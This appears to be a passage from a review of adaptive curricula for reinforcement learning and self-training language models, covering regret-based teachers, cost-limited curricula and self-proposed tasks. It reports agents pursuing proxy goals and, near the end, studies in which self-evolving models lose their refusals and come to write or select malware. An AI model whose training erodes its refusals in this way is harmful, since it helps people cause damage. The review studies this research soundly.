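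Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal. A share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and the share may be far higher in deployment.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy on every level. If both are 1%, for example, a student could get the best possible return on 99% of levels and zero on the rest, and its average would be at most 0.01 below the best.

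Their second theorem is that if a student's largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best on *any* distribution of levels, however rare those levels were in training. They assume the student can see the whole level. It could then in principle act perfectly on each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero and the student's regret is at most ε on every level. This removes the conflict at the pond, because a robot that can see how thick the ice is can cross when it is thick and walk round when it is thin. The researchers also show that the bound gets worse only in proportion to the teacher's error in finding the levels with the most regret.

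When the student can't see everything, the guarantee weakens by the difference between the smallest possible worst-case regret over all levels and the smallest possible regret on the levels met in use. If the robot meets only thin ice, that difference is 0.143, the gap between the mixture's 0.657 and the cautious policy's 0.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like the one behind ReMiDi could close this gap. It would help on levels the student can tell apart from those that cause the worst-case regret, but not at the pond. The teacher uses both pond levels at equilibrium, so the refinement would leave the student crossing two times in seven.

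#### Three mazes for a mouse

The experiments used three kinds of 13 × 13 maze, all of which the student could see in full:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is the top-left corner. Distinguishing levels have the cheese somewhere else.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is a dish. Distinguishing levels have the dish and the cheese in different places, and taking the dish ends the episode.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it pays to pick up every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to collect keys wastes time.

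The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained students on random levels, with Robust PLR and with ACCEL, and tested them on distinguishing levels. ACCEL's edits could move walls but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Each teacher used one of two regret scores. One was the student's highest return so far on the level minus its latest average return. The other replaced that highest return with the true maximum, which a path-finding program computed.

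Students trained on random levels pursued the proxy until α reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced students that pursued the cheese at α = 1%, and some did so at lower values. ACCEL with the true maximum performed well in all three environments at every positive α, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. Robust PLR with the estimated maximum was the least reliable of the regret-based methods overall.

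Training longer on random levels was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, students trained on random levels slowly improved at α = 0.1% after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, they still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. However, regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps on the same hardware, because the teacher also has to try out levels.

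In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than random levels. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so a student rarely gets a high return there by luck. The highest return so far therefore underestimated what was possible, and levels with high true regret got low scores. ACCEL then filled its buffer with copies of the wrong levels, and this editing made its results worse than Robust PLR's. ACCEL did well with the true maximum, so the failure came from the estimate used in the score.

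At α = 0, no ranking can help, because there are no relevant levels to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese or swap the numbers of keys and chests, which prevented misgeneralisation even at α = 0. That result depends on someone having made the cheese's position a free parameter. Protecting a floor would likewise require a generator that can build the hazard.

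These experiments come close to an ideal case for PAIRED's theorem. In the two cheese environments, discounting is so mild that any success within the 128-step limit is worth at least 0.88. Returns for success therefore vary by at most 0.12, while the gap between failure and the worst success is 0.88. The student sees the whole maze and can solve every solvable one. But when the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some trained students still failed to collect it from certain positions. The main results are average returns, which could hide a failure rate well above one in a hundred. Ignoring the cheese is a failure at the task, so the study supports the idea that regret can correct rare failures, but it did not measure harm.

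### How a moving threshold magnifies rare failures

Suppose α is 1% and Robust PLR has scored 10,000 mazes, about 100 of them distinguishing. The student always heads for the corner. Its regret is near zero on the ordinary mazes and close to 1 on most of the 100, so those rise to the top of the buffer. In the study's settings, scores determine 90% of the replay probability, and the ranking is steep enough to give almost all of that to the top few levels. The student could then spend about 90% of its training on distinguishing levels, even though they make up only 1% of the levels generated. The measured increases varied, but regret-based teachers chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, except in runs with the estimated maximum in Keys and Chests.

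A relative threshold has an advantage here. Once the student collects the cheese in 95% of attempts on those levels, its regret there is about 0.05. A fixed rule that kept only levels with a regret above 0.5 would have dropped them long before. A ranking keeps them near the top as long as the student does even better elsewhere, so the threshold falls as the student fails less often, and training continues to target the remaining failures. But the ranking doesn't show whether those failures are now rare enough.

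The search also gets harder as it succeeds. If the student fails a level once in 100 attempts and the teacher tests the student on it once, the teacher sees no failure 99% of the time. Finding the last failures takes many attempts per level, just as testing the floor does.

This depends on the reward reliably favouring the true goal on distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that it does, but warn that in practice reward functions may be wrong in exactly such corner cases. If the reward ignores lava, the rare levels where a student wades through it have no extra regret and stay at the bottom of the ranking.

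## Curricula with an explicit limit on cost

The obvious way to keep a teacher from leading the student into harm is to give it the cost as well as the reward. Koprulu and colleagues did this with Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), which adds a condition on cost to an earlier method, CURROT. They compared SCG with eight alternatives.

### CURROT and the safety maze

CURROT (Curricula via Optimal Transport), which Pascal Klink and colleagues published in 2022, starts with easy levels and gradually moves them towards the target distribution. In each round it searches for the distribution closest to the target under two constraints. The student's estimated return on every level in the new distribution must be at least a fixed threshold, ζ, and the distribution must stay close to the levels on which the student has recently succeeded. CURROT measures closeness by Wasserstein distance, which depends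 on how far the levels of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

The threshold works like the lower end of POET's band. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits CURROT's good results partly to its focus on tasks at this threshold.

In the safety maze of Koprulu and colleagues, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the target goals lie along the top row. A safe route goes around an area of hazards, running along the bottom, up the right side and back along the top. A level consists of a goal position and a tolerance, which is how close the agent must get to the goal to succeed. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it arrives, and entering the hazards incurs a cost of 0.25.

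The straight line from the bottom row to the top row crosses the hazards. Wasserstein distance doesn't account for them, so CURROT moves the goals straight through them. These goals are close to the start, so a student can get a good return by walking into the hazards.

### How SCG chooses levels

SCG keeps CURROT's two conditions and adds a third, that the student's estimated cost on each level must be no more than a threshold D̃. It also keeps a buffer of successful levels as a base for the next distribution. What counts as a success changes over three phases:

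1. *Safe levels.* A level counts if the student's cost there is no higher than the median cost in the buffer. SCG searches near the buffer's levels, giving most weight to the cheapest. The phase ends when the median falls to D̃.
2. *High-return levels.* A level counts if the student's return is at least the buffer's median return. The phase ends when that median reaches ζ.
3. *Approach to the target.* A level counts if the return is at least ζ and the cost is at most D̃. SCG now moves the levels towards the target, much as CURROT does.

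In the first phase, even the test for safety is relative. Suppose the buffer holds levels with costs of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A new level with a cost of 5 counts as safe because the median is 6. Once the median has dropped to 3, a cost of 5 no longer does. A relative test makes sense here because an untrained student may break any fixed limit on nearly every level, leaving the teacher with nothing to choose from. The paper's pseudocode still uses the two medians in the third phase, where the text describes fixed thresholds, so it isn't clear that the test ever becomes fixed.

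The threshold the teacher uses to choose levels, D̃, is also looser than the floor, D. Koprulu and colleagues set D to zero, but they set D̃ to 0.25 in the safety maze and 1 elsewhere. The limit of zero applies when SCG trains the student with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty on cost during training.

Halving D̃ from 1 to 0.5 in one domain made the teacher stricter but didn't make the student safer. Violations during training were sometimes lower, but results varied much more, and several runs ended with students that still incurred costs on the target levels.

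With a floor of zero, a limit on the average cost is the same as a limit on every level, because costs can't be negative and an average of zero means no cost in any episode. Koprulu and colleagues nevertheless checked individual target levels. In the median run, the trained students reached the goal at no cost on all of these levels, except some in one domain where the goal was just above the hazards.

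### What the experiments found

The researchers used three domains:

- the safety maze, with 10 runs per method
- safety-goal, where a simulated car finds its way to a goal using distance sensors, with 5 runs
- safety-push, where the agent has to push a box to the goal and can get stuck in a dead end, also with 5 runs

Every method used PPO-Lagrangian to train the student. The baselines included PLR, Goal GAN, ALP-GMM, CURROT and SPDL, which is related to CURROT. Another baseline had no curriculum and trained on the target levels from the start. Two others were simple modifications of CURROT, one with a condition on cost alone and one that subtracted cost from return.

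In all three domains, SCG's students had a median final cost of zero and the highest median success rate. CURROT's students also reached zero cost, but they matched SCG's success rate only in the safety maze, where they committed many more violations during training. PLR, SPDL, Goal GAN and ALP-GMM did worse overall. Results were similar in a fourth domain, reported in the paper's appendix.

The main measure of safety during training was constraint violation regret on the curriculum's own levels. A student that never leaves its starting corner scores zero on this measure, so Koprulu and colleagues used it to compare only methods whose students also learned the task. Among those methods, SCG had the lowest constraint violation regret in every domain.

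In the safety maze, SCG's total regret on the target levels was the last to flatten. Its students had fewer accidents during training partly because they practised on other levels, and they took longer to become safe on the target ones. This tradeoff is reasonable if accidents during training are harmful and nobody uses the agent before training ends.

These results support adding a cost condition, with some reservations. Koprulu and colleagues designed the domains so that a teacher that ignores cost would move into the hazards on its way to the target, which is the problem SCG was built to solve. PLR was also at a disadvantage because it is designed for a list of separate levels, and these levels vary continuously. The researchers didn't test POET, PAIRED or ACCEL, so it is unknown how a cost condition would affect them.

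#### Which phases matter

The researchers tested versions of SCG with parts removed in safety-push, running each version five times. With both of the first two phases removed, SCG had the highest constraint violation regret and was the only version that missed the top median success rate. Removing only the safety phase raised violations slightly, but several runs produced students that were unsafe on the target levels. Removing only the high-return phase made little difference apart from slightly slower learning. The early search for safe levels therefore seems to matter more than the search for high returns, at least in this domain.

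SCG gives no guarantee about how many violations will occur during training. If its starting levels are all dangerous, it may need several rounds to find safe ones, and the student has accidents in the meantime. Koprulu and colleagues suggest combining SCG with a learning algorithm that guarantees safety.

### When a cost limit stalls learning

The two modified versions of CURROT help to explain why SCG needs a condition on return as well as one on cost. Suppose ζ is 0.6 and D̃ is 0.25, and a student behaves in one of four ways on the same level. The returns and costs are invented:

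| Behaviour | Return | Cost | CURROT | Cost only | Penalty | SCG, third phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Cuts through the hazards | 1 | 2 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Clips a corner of the hazards | 0.95 | 0.3 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Goes round | 0.7 | 0 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The cost-only teacher passes a level even if the student stands still, so it can move all the way to the target while the student learns nothing. It can even put goals in the hazards, because a goal there adds no cost as long as the student stays away from it. The penalty teacher detects when the student stands still, but it passes a level on which the student does a little harm if the return is high.

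In the safety maze, both versions had about as many violations as SCG, or fewer, but their success rates varied a lot from run to run. Training without a curriculum had the lowest constraint violation regret there, but it also did not consistently produce good students. The researchers suggest that these students may have become too cautious.

A suite of tasks built on the video game Doom shows the effect more clearly. In one of them, Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and pays a cost for picking up poison. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, compared several learning algorithms on three versions of each task, with five runs each:

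| Remedy Rush | Reward, easiest | Cost, easiest | Reward, hardest | Cost, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 50.78 | 52.44 | 53.16 | 68.27 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 28.21 | 6.75 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PPO, penalty adjusted during training | 38.19 | 4.90 | 13.51 | 5.14 |

When cost was simply subtracted from the reward, the agent did fairly well on the easiest version and collected almost nothing on the hardest. The designers made sure agents could always avoid the costs, so doing nothing wasn't the only safe option.

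A hand-made curriculum helped the agent earn more reward under a fixed cost limit. The researchers trained one agent for 100 million steps on each of the three versions, in an order that was set by hand and didn't depend on the agent's progress. They trained another for 300 million steps on the hardest version alone. Both agents used the adjustable penalty. On the hardest Remedy Rush, the curriculum raised the reward from 6.65 to 18.82 and the cost from 3.89 to 4.90. The increase in cost fits the researchers' explanation that easier levels kept the agent from becoming overly cautious. In a second task, the reward rose by a third and the cost barely changed.

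#### A safe region that shrinks to nothing

A student can also stall because it misjudges what is safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) studied agents that learn a "safe set" from demonstrations and then explore only inside it. In a simple navigation task, an agent with fewer than 125 demonstrations never reached the goal. Each failed attempt made the agent less confident, so its safe set shrank. After 50 updates the set was practically empty, and the agent stayed where it started.

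Their remedy, optimistic forgetting, discards recent episodes if the agent has been doing badly. This kept the safe set open, and 25 demonstrations were then enough. The risk is that the method deliberately makes the agent's estimate of whether it can reach the goal more optimistic. A wrong estimate does little harm in a simulator, but anyone using the method on a real robot would want to know how often the estimate was wrong.

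#### Levels with no safe way through

Driving simulators often use a program that makes the surrounding traffic as dangerous as possible for the student. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) warn that such programs produce crashes nobody could avoid, such as a sudden rear-end collision from a blind spot. As in a sealed maze, the student has nothing to learn from, and its driving gradually becomes too conservative.

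AlignADV selects scenarios with one fixed test and one moving test. The fixed test accepts a scenario only if at least one possible policy would get through it with a score above a set safety threshold. The moving test then favours scenarios that suit the student's current ability, which a separate network predicts without running the simulation. Compared with earlier methods, AlignADV needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps and reduced collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic.

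The fixed test is only approximate in practice because no one can check every possible policy. The researchers instead fine-tuned the scenario generator on the results of a rule-based expert driver, which makes solvable scenarios more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Like POET's caps on its obstacles, the threshold limits only what the teacher may build.

### Tightening the limit gradually

The cost limit affects how difficult a task is. In the Doom tasks, stricter limits led to lower rewards, and *CRAX*, by Tomilin and colleagues, lets researchers make a task harder or easier by changing only the limit. A teacher could therefore adjust difficulty by changing the limit while keeping the levels the same.

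Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, built a teacher that adjusts the cost limit to the student's performance. An episode earns its reward only if its total cost is within the limit. A beginner almost never meets the final limit, so training on it directly would give the student almost no reward to learn from. The teacher instead starts with a loose limit and always picks the tightest one at which the student still gets an average return of at least 0.5, stopping at the final limit.

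A toy problem shows the benefit. An agent walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each of H forks. Costs rise from the leftmost end point to the rightmost, and only the leftmost meets the final limit. An agent that chooses at random reaches it on average once in 2^H attempts. The teacher first sets the limit so that the left half of the tree earns a reward, which teaches the agent to go left at the first fork. It then tightens the limit to the left quarter, which teaches the second fork, and so on. With this curriculum, the number of attempts needed grows only as H³.

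For a tree with 30 forks, training under the final limit takes about a billion attempts to get a single reward. With the gradual limit, the theorem's formula gives about 41,000 attempts in total if δ, the allowed chance of error, is 5%. However, the theorem guarantees only that the agent goes left with probability 29/31 at each fork, which gives it about a 14% chance of going left at all 30. Such an agent gets regular rewards and can keep learning, but it still breaks the limit most of the time.

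The researchers also tested the method in grids where each step on lava adds 1 to the cost and the final limit is zero. Over ten runs, it beat both training under the final limit from the start and training with limits chosen at random. In another test, which limited the length of a language model's answers to maths problems, 74% of answers were correct and short enough with the method, compared with 61% under the final limit throughout.

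This design moves the limit during training but tests the finished agent against a fixed standard. Tzannetos and colleagues note that SCG limits only the average cost, so it doesn't cover their stricter requirement. But their own method lets the student walk through lava early in training, so it is unsuitable when safety must hold in every training episode, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires.

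### An instructor that steps in before harm

An older design keeps the student safe by interrupting it. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle with training wheels. An automatic instructor has a set of interventions. Each intervention has a set of states that trigger it and a rule for moving the student from those states to a safe one. The instructor doesn't need to know how to do the task.

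The student is safe throughout training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and the student can't move from a non-trigger state to an unsafe state in one step. The instructor then always intervenes before the student reaches an unsafe state.

A second condition ensures that the student is still safe after the instructor leaves. It counts rescues as well as failures, because any rescue might have been a failure without the instructor. For example, if the floor allows failure in 5% of episodes, a student who averages at most 0.04 rescues per episode and fails in at most 1% of episodes despite the instructor stays within it.

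The curriculum is the order of the interventions. The instructor moves to the next one when the student earns a high enough return and needs few enough rescues. Turchetta and colleagues found these thresholds by training a series of students and adjusting the values after each one. Every intervention is safe by itself, so every order is safe and the instructor can adapt the difficulty freely. In SCG, a badly chosen level can cause an accident, so the teacher can't adapt the difficulty freely.

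The choice of intervention still affects learning. In a grid where the student had to cross a frozen lake, one intervention sent the student back to the start whenever it came next to a hole. Students trained only with this intervention didn't explore enough to reach the goal. Students trained with a gentler version, which moved them back one step, reached the goal but stopped improving because they came to rely on mistakes being reversible. Starting with a gentle intervention and switching to the strict one worked best.

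In a harder test, students learned to land a simulated spacecraft. The instructor had a narrow and a wide funnel around the landing pad, and rescued any student that left the funnel. The results are averages over ten students:

| Instructor | Successful landings | Failures after training | Failures per student in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow funnel | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
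| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| None | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The instructor prevented nearly all failures during training, with little loss in final performance. After training, the students still failed about one landing in ten, slightly more often than students that had been allowed to crash during training. Safe training therefore didn't produce an agent that would meet a strict minimum success rate.

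The method also needs an instructor that can reliably rescue the student. In the simulator, the instructor could stop the spacecraft in mid-air and move it somewhere else, which isn't possible with a real one. In the later *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), the teacher is a policy already trained on a related task, and it intervenes by changing the student's actions. This avoids resets but requires the teacher to know something about the task.

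### Guarantees from sampled runs

None of the experiments with SCG bounds how often the trained student will fall below the floor. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) try to calculate such a bound in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, and use the same calculation to choose what the student trains on next.

The researchers first train a policy with ordinary PPO for 100,000 episodes. They then run it 1,000 times, mark each run as safe or unsafe, and use the results to draw two boundaries around the states that seem safe, one strict and one generous. The evidence is unclear for states between the two boundaries. In a second phase of 100,000 episodes, the student starts from states that tend to lead into this uncertain region, and the researchers then recalculate the boundaries.

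The result is a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a run breaks the safety rule, with the allowed chance of error, δ, set at 0.001. The researchers tested a four-legged robot (Ant) and a cart balancing a pole (CartPole):

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Second phase: ordinary PPO | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Second phase: Genetic Curriculum | 14–45% | 6–24% |
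| Second phase: Curriculum Adversarial Training | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Second phase: their method | 9–18% | 10–15% |

Their method gave the narrowest range in both environments, but a narrow range is little evidence of whether the policy is safe enough. With bounds of 10% and 15%, the CartPole policy would meet a floor that allows violations in 20% of runs and fail one that allows 1%, but it could meet or fail one that allows 12%. The figures are also means over several training runs, so the bounds for a single policy may be wider.

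The guarantee applies to one frozen policy and doesn't limit violations during either phase of training. Prashant and Easwaran also assume that the policy is safe at every starting state and that runs in deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled ones, so the 1,000 runs have to come from the target distribution.

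## Language models that write their own tasks

In most of the systems described so far, engineers choose the free parameters, such as wall positions or stump heights, and the teacher sets their values. A language model can write a whole task, as a program or as a question in plain text, so nobody has to list the parameters first. The teacher still has to identify which tasks suit the student. Most systems that use language models this way do so roughly as SFL does, by letting the student try each task several times and comparing the results.

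### Levels written as programs

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* presents DiCode, a system that trains an agent to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and armour, and fights through dungeon floors. On Craftax, earlier curriculum methods choose only the random seed, which fixes the terrain. In DiCode, a language model writes a Python program that sets the starting conditions, some of the rules and a goal. A program might put a workbench next to the agent or make monsters weaker. Each program counts as one level, although it produces a new layout in every episode.

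DiCode makes a new level in four steps:

1. Choose a parent level that the agent solves in at least half of its attempts, and whose existing offspring, if it has any, all have success rates below 25%.
2. Show the language model the parent's description and the agent's success rates, both on that level and in the real game, and ask it to describe a new level.
3. Have the model turn the description into a program.
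4. Run the agent in the new level for a short time and discard the program if it crashes.

In DiCode, a new level can enter training as soon as it runs, whatever its difficulty. DiCode uses learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, to choose parents and to decide which old levels to replay. If three possible parents have success rates of 50%, 75% and 90%, their learnabilities are 0.25, 0.19 and 0.09, and DiCode picks them with probabilities of about 47%, 36% and 17%. A fifth of all training is in the real game.

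The success rate measures difficulty only if the agent is trying to reach the goal. Craftax gives many small rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, and an agent could collect those and ignore the level's goal. The low success rate would then make the level look too hard to the language model. DiCode therefore adds a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the agent's latest average return in the real game. The bonus has to grow with the agent's return, or the small rewards would eventually outweigh it.

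The researchers trained agents for 2 billion steps and tested them in 1,024 unfamiliar worlds. The full system had eight runs, and the altered versions had five:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion) | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
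| No curriculum | 41.59 |
| Language model sees neither the parent nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best rival method. They defeated two late-game enemies in 15% and 11% of episodes, while no rival defeated either. The strongest rival overall was ordinary training without a curriculum, ahead of PLR and SFL. Those two methods' weaker results probably reflect the limits of terrain seeds more than flaws in the methods, because changing the seed can't make armour easier to build.

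Choosing parent levels by learnability added only about 2 points to the average return. But when DiCode chose parents at random, success against the two late-game enemies fell below 1%. The larger gains came from letting the language model reshape the level and telling it how the agent was doing. The average success rate on training levels stayed near one half for most of the run, so the language model was making levels harder at about the rate the agent improved.

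### Rewards for setting problems

In DiCode, the language model's weights stay fixed and a separate agent learns. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained one language model to be both teacher and student. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks the answers, so training needs no human-written problems or solutions.

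The solver tries each task several times. If its success rate is p, the proposer's reward is

0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues write that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty. Taken literally, it gives the most to tasks the solver almost never solves. But the solver makes only a limited number of attempts, and on a very hard task they usually all fail, which earns nothing. With n attempts at a task whose true success rate is p, the proposer's average reward is

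(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

With ten attempts, this is highest when p is about 23%, but with 100 it would be highest at about 5%. The number of attempts therefore affects how hard the tasks should be, as well as how much computation is needed.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use two copies of a language model. One copy, the challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the solver, answers each of them ten times. There is no program to check the answers, so R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the challenger's reward is

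1 − 2·|p − ½|.

R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are similar to each other, the reward for each of those questions drops by 0.25, but no reward can go below zero.

The table compares the two rewards before any penalty. For Absolute Zero, the rate is the share of answers that are correct, and for R-Zero it is the share that match the most common answer. R-Zero has no entry at zero because at least one answer always matches.

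| Rate | Absolute Zero, if measured exactly | Absolute Zero, average over ten attempts | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward peaks at one half, as learnability does, while Absolute Zero's tends to be higher for harder tasks. R-Zero's challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains only on those for which three to seven of its ten answers agree. These limits are fixed, like those of POET's band, but the scores change as training proceeds.

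Both methods made models better at reasoning. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 42.6 to 49.9 in the main results, although the abstract reports a slightly smaller gain of 6.5 points. Questions from an untrained challenger raised the same model's score only to 45.0, so learning to write questions of the right difficulty helped.

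#### When the answers get worse

R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct even when it is wrong, a problem Absolute Zero avoids by running code. If the correct answer to a question is 15, but the solver answers 12 in five attempts and 15 in three, the challenger gets the full reward, and training then rewards the solver for answering 12. A badly worded question with two reasonable readings could also split the answers evenly and look ideal.

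Huang and colleagues checked the accuracy of R-Zero's own answers by sampling 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. R-Zero's answers were right for 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder, with the first-round solver answering 59% of the first set correctly and 47% of the third.

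The 4-billion-parameter model's maths score also fell, from a peak of 49.1 after the third round to 46.5 after the fourth, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues call the worsening answers a potential bottleneck. The difficulty reward does not detect them, because a solver's answers to a question can be evenly split whether or not the most common one is right.

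#### Successors

Newer systems mostly keep R-Zero's reward but change other parts of the method. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the challenger trains for five steps and then the solver for ten. The solver's accuracy drops sharply every time a new set of questions arrives, then recovers as it trains. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps the reward and the repetition penalty but uses a diagnosis to guide what the challenger writes. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train a challenger and uses the reward only to select sets of questions. It takes nine answers per question, so an even split is impossible and the highest possible reward is 8/9.

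Other papers doubt that agreement is enough. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards the challenger for questions on which several different solvers disagree, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that use tools to answer questions about images, objects that an even split in the solver's answers shows only that the solver is uncertain. The question may not need a tool, and if it doesn't, practising it won't teach the model to use one.

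### Safety before and after self-training

None of these rewards measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought during training with Absolute Zero. They call this an "uh-oh moment" and ask for more work on safety-aware training. They don't report how often it happened, so the observation can't show whether training made such chains of thought more common.

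Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, made the comparison with numbers. They use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's self-improvement leads to harmful results that nobody intended. They took four models that Zhao and colleagues had trained with Absolute Zero and compared them with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Three of the tests make harmful requests and count the share of safe responses. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, asks for malicious code in 160 different ways and counts refusals. Each cell gives the percentage before and after self-training:

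| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell, with moderate drops of about 3 to 12 points on the first three tests. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller coding model went from refusing about 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. The same model's score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 54.0 to 72.6, so anyone looking only at its reasoning scores would have seen a clear success.

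Shao and colleagues also repeated the training for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, with no sudden collapse.

They found a similar change in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer from tasks that a curriculum generator makes harder as the agent improves. The share of 140 test cases in which the agent completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It rose from 18.2% to 71.4% in the phishing website category, but fell in one of the ten categories. Each category has few cases, so the overall figure is more reliable than the category figures.

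These experiments with Absolute Zero began with base models, which developers normally give further safety training before releasing them as assistants. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three models that already had such training: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained each with Absolute Zero and with another method, EVOL-RL, and tested them on 520 harmful requests. The models refused 96–99% of the requests at first and about 70–75% after 500 steps, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. A refusal rate that starts near 100% can therefore fall further than one that starts at 64%.

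#### Is the moving threshold to blame?

Nobody has shown that the difficulty reward causes the decline. The self-set tasks themselves don't seem to cause it. Shao and colleagues examined one model's generated problems and solutions and found ordinary coding exercises with nothing explicitly harmful in them.

Shao and colleagues then collected all the problems the model had solved correctly during self-play, along with its solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning or rewards. The HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after normal self-play. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to optimise for the task caused the drop, which fits earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

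The experiment is evidence against the difficulty reward being the only cause of the drop in safety, but it doesn't rule out a contribution. The imitated problems came from the adaptive curriculum, so the second model trained on tasks that the difficulty reward had already shaped. A cleaner test would keep the self-play and the solver's reward but give the proposer the same reward for every valid task. If safety fell just as far, the moving threshold would not explain the drop.

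Other results from the same study show that safety can fall without any such threshold. In one experiment, a program searched for the best way to combine several calls to a language model, judging each arrangement by its performance on a fixed set of coding problems. The model's weights never changed, but refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because a step that chose the best of several answers tended to select the most complete malware.

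The EVOL-RL results might be more conclusive, but descriptions of the method conflict. Liu and colleagues describe it as training on problems the model generates, while Huang and colleagues list it among methods that need an existing set of problems. If Huang and colleagues are right, refusals fell by a similar amount whether or not the model chose its own tasks.

### Limits on what the model may write

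Since a language model can write almost anything, these systems check its tasks before using them. Absolute Zero accepts a program only if it runs without errors and returns something, avoids a list of packages that could damage the computer, and gives the same output when Python runs it twice. These three criteria stay the same regardless of how good the solver is.

The first test also ensures that most tasks, unlike a sealed maze, have a solution. Python has already computed the output from the proposer's own input, so that input is a valid answer. The third test keeps out tasks decided by chance, which often get difficulty scores that wrongly mark them as useful practice. But it compares only two runs, so a program that prints the result of a fair coin toss would pass half the time.

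*SpatialEvo* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, uses geometry in place of Python. A program checks whether each question makes sense for the scene and calculates the correct answer. If a question is invalid, the program gives the reason and the solver practises explaining it. DiCode's check is much weaker, because a level can run without errors and still have a goal the agent can't reach.

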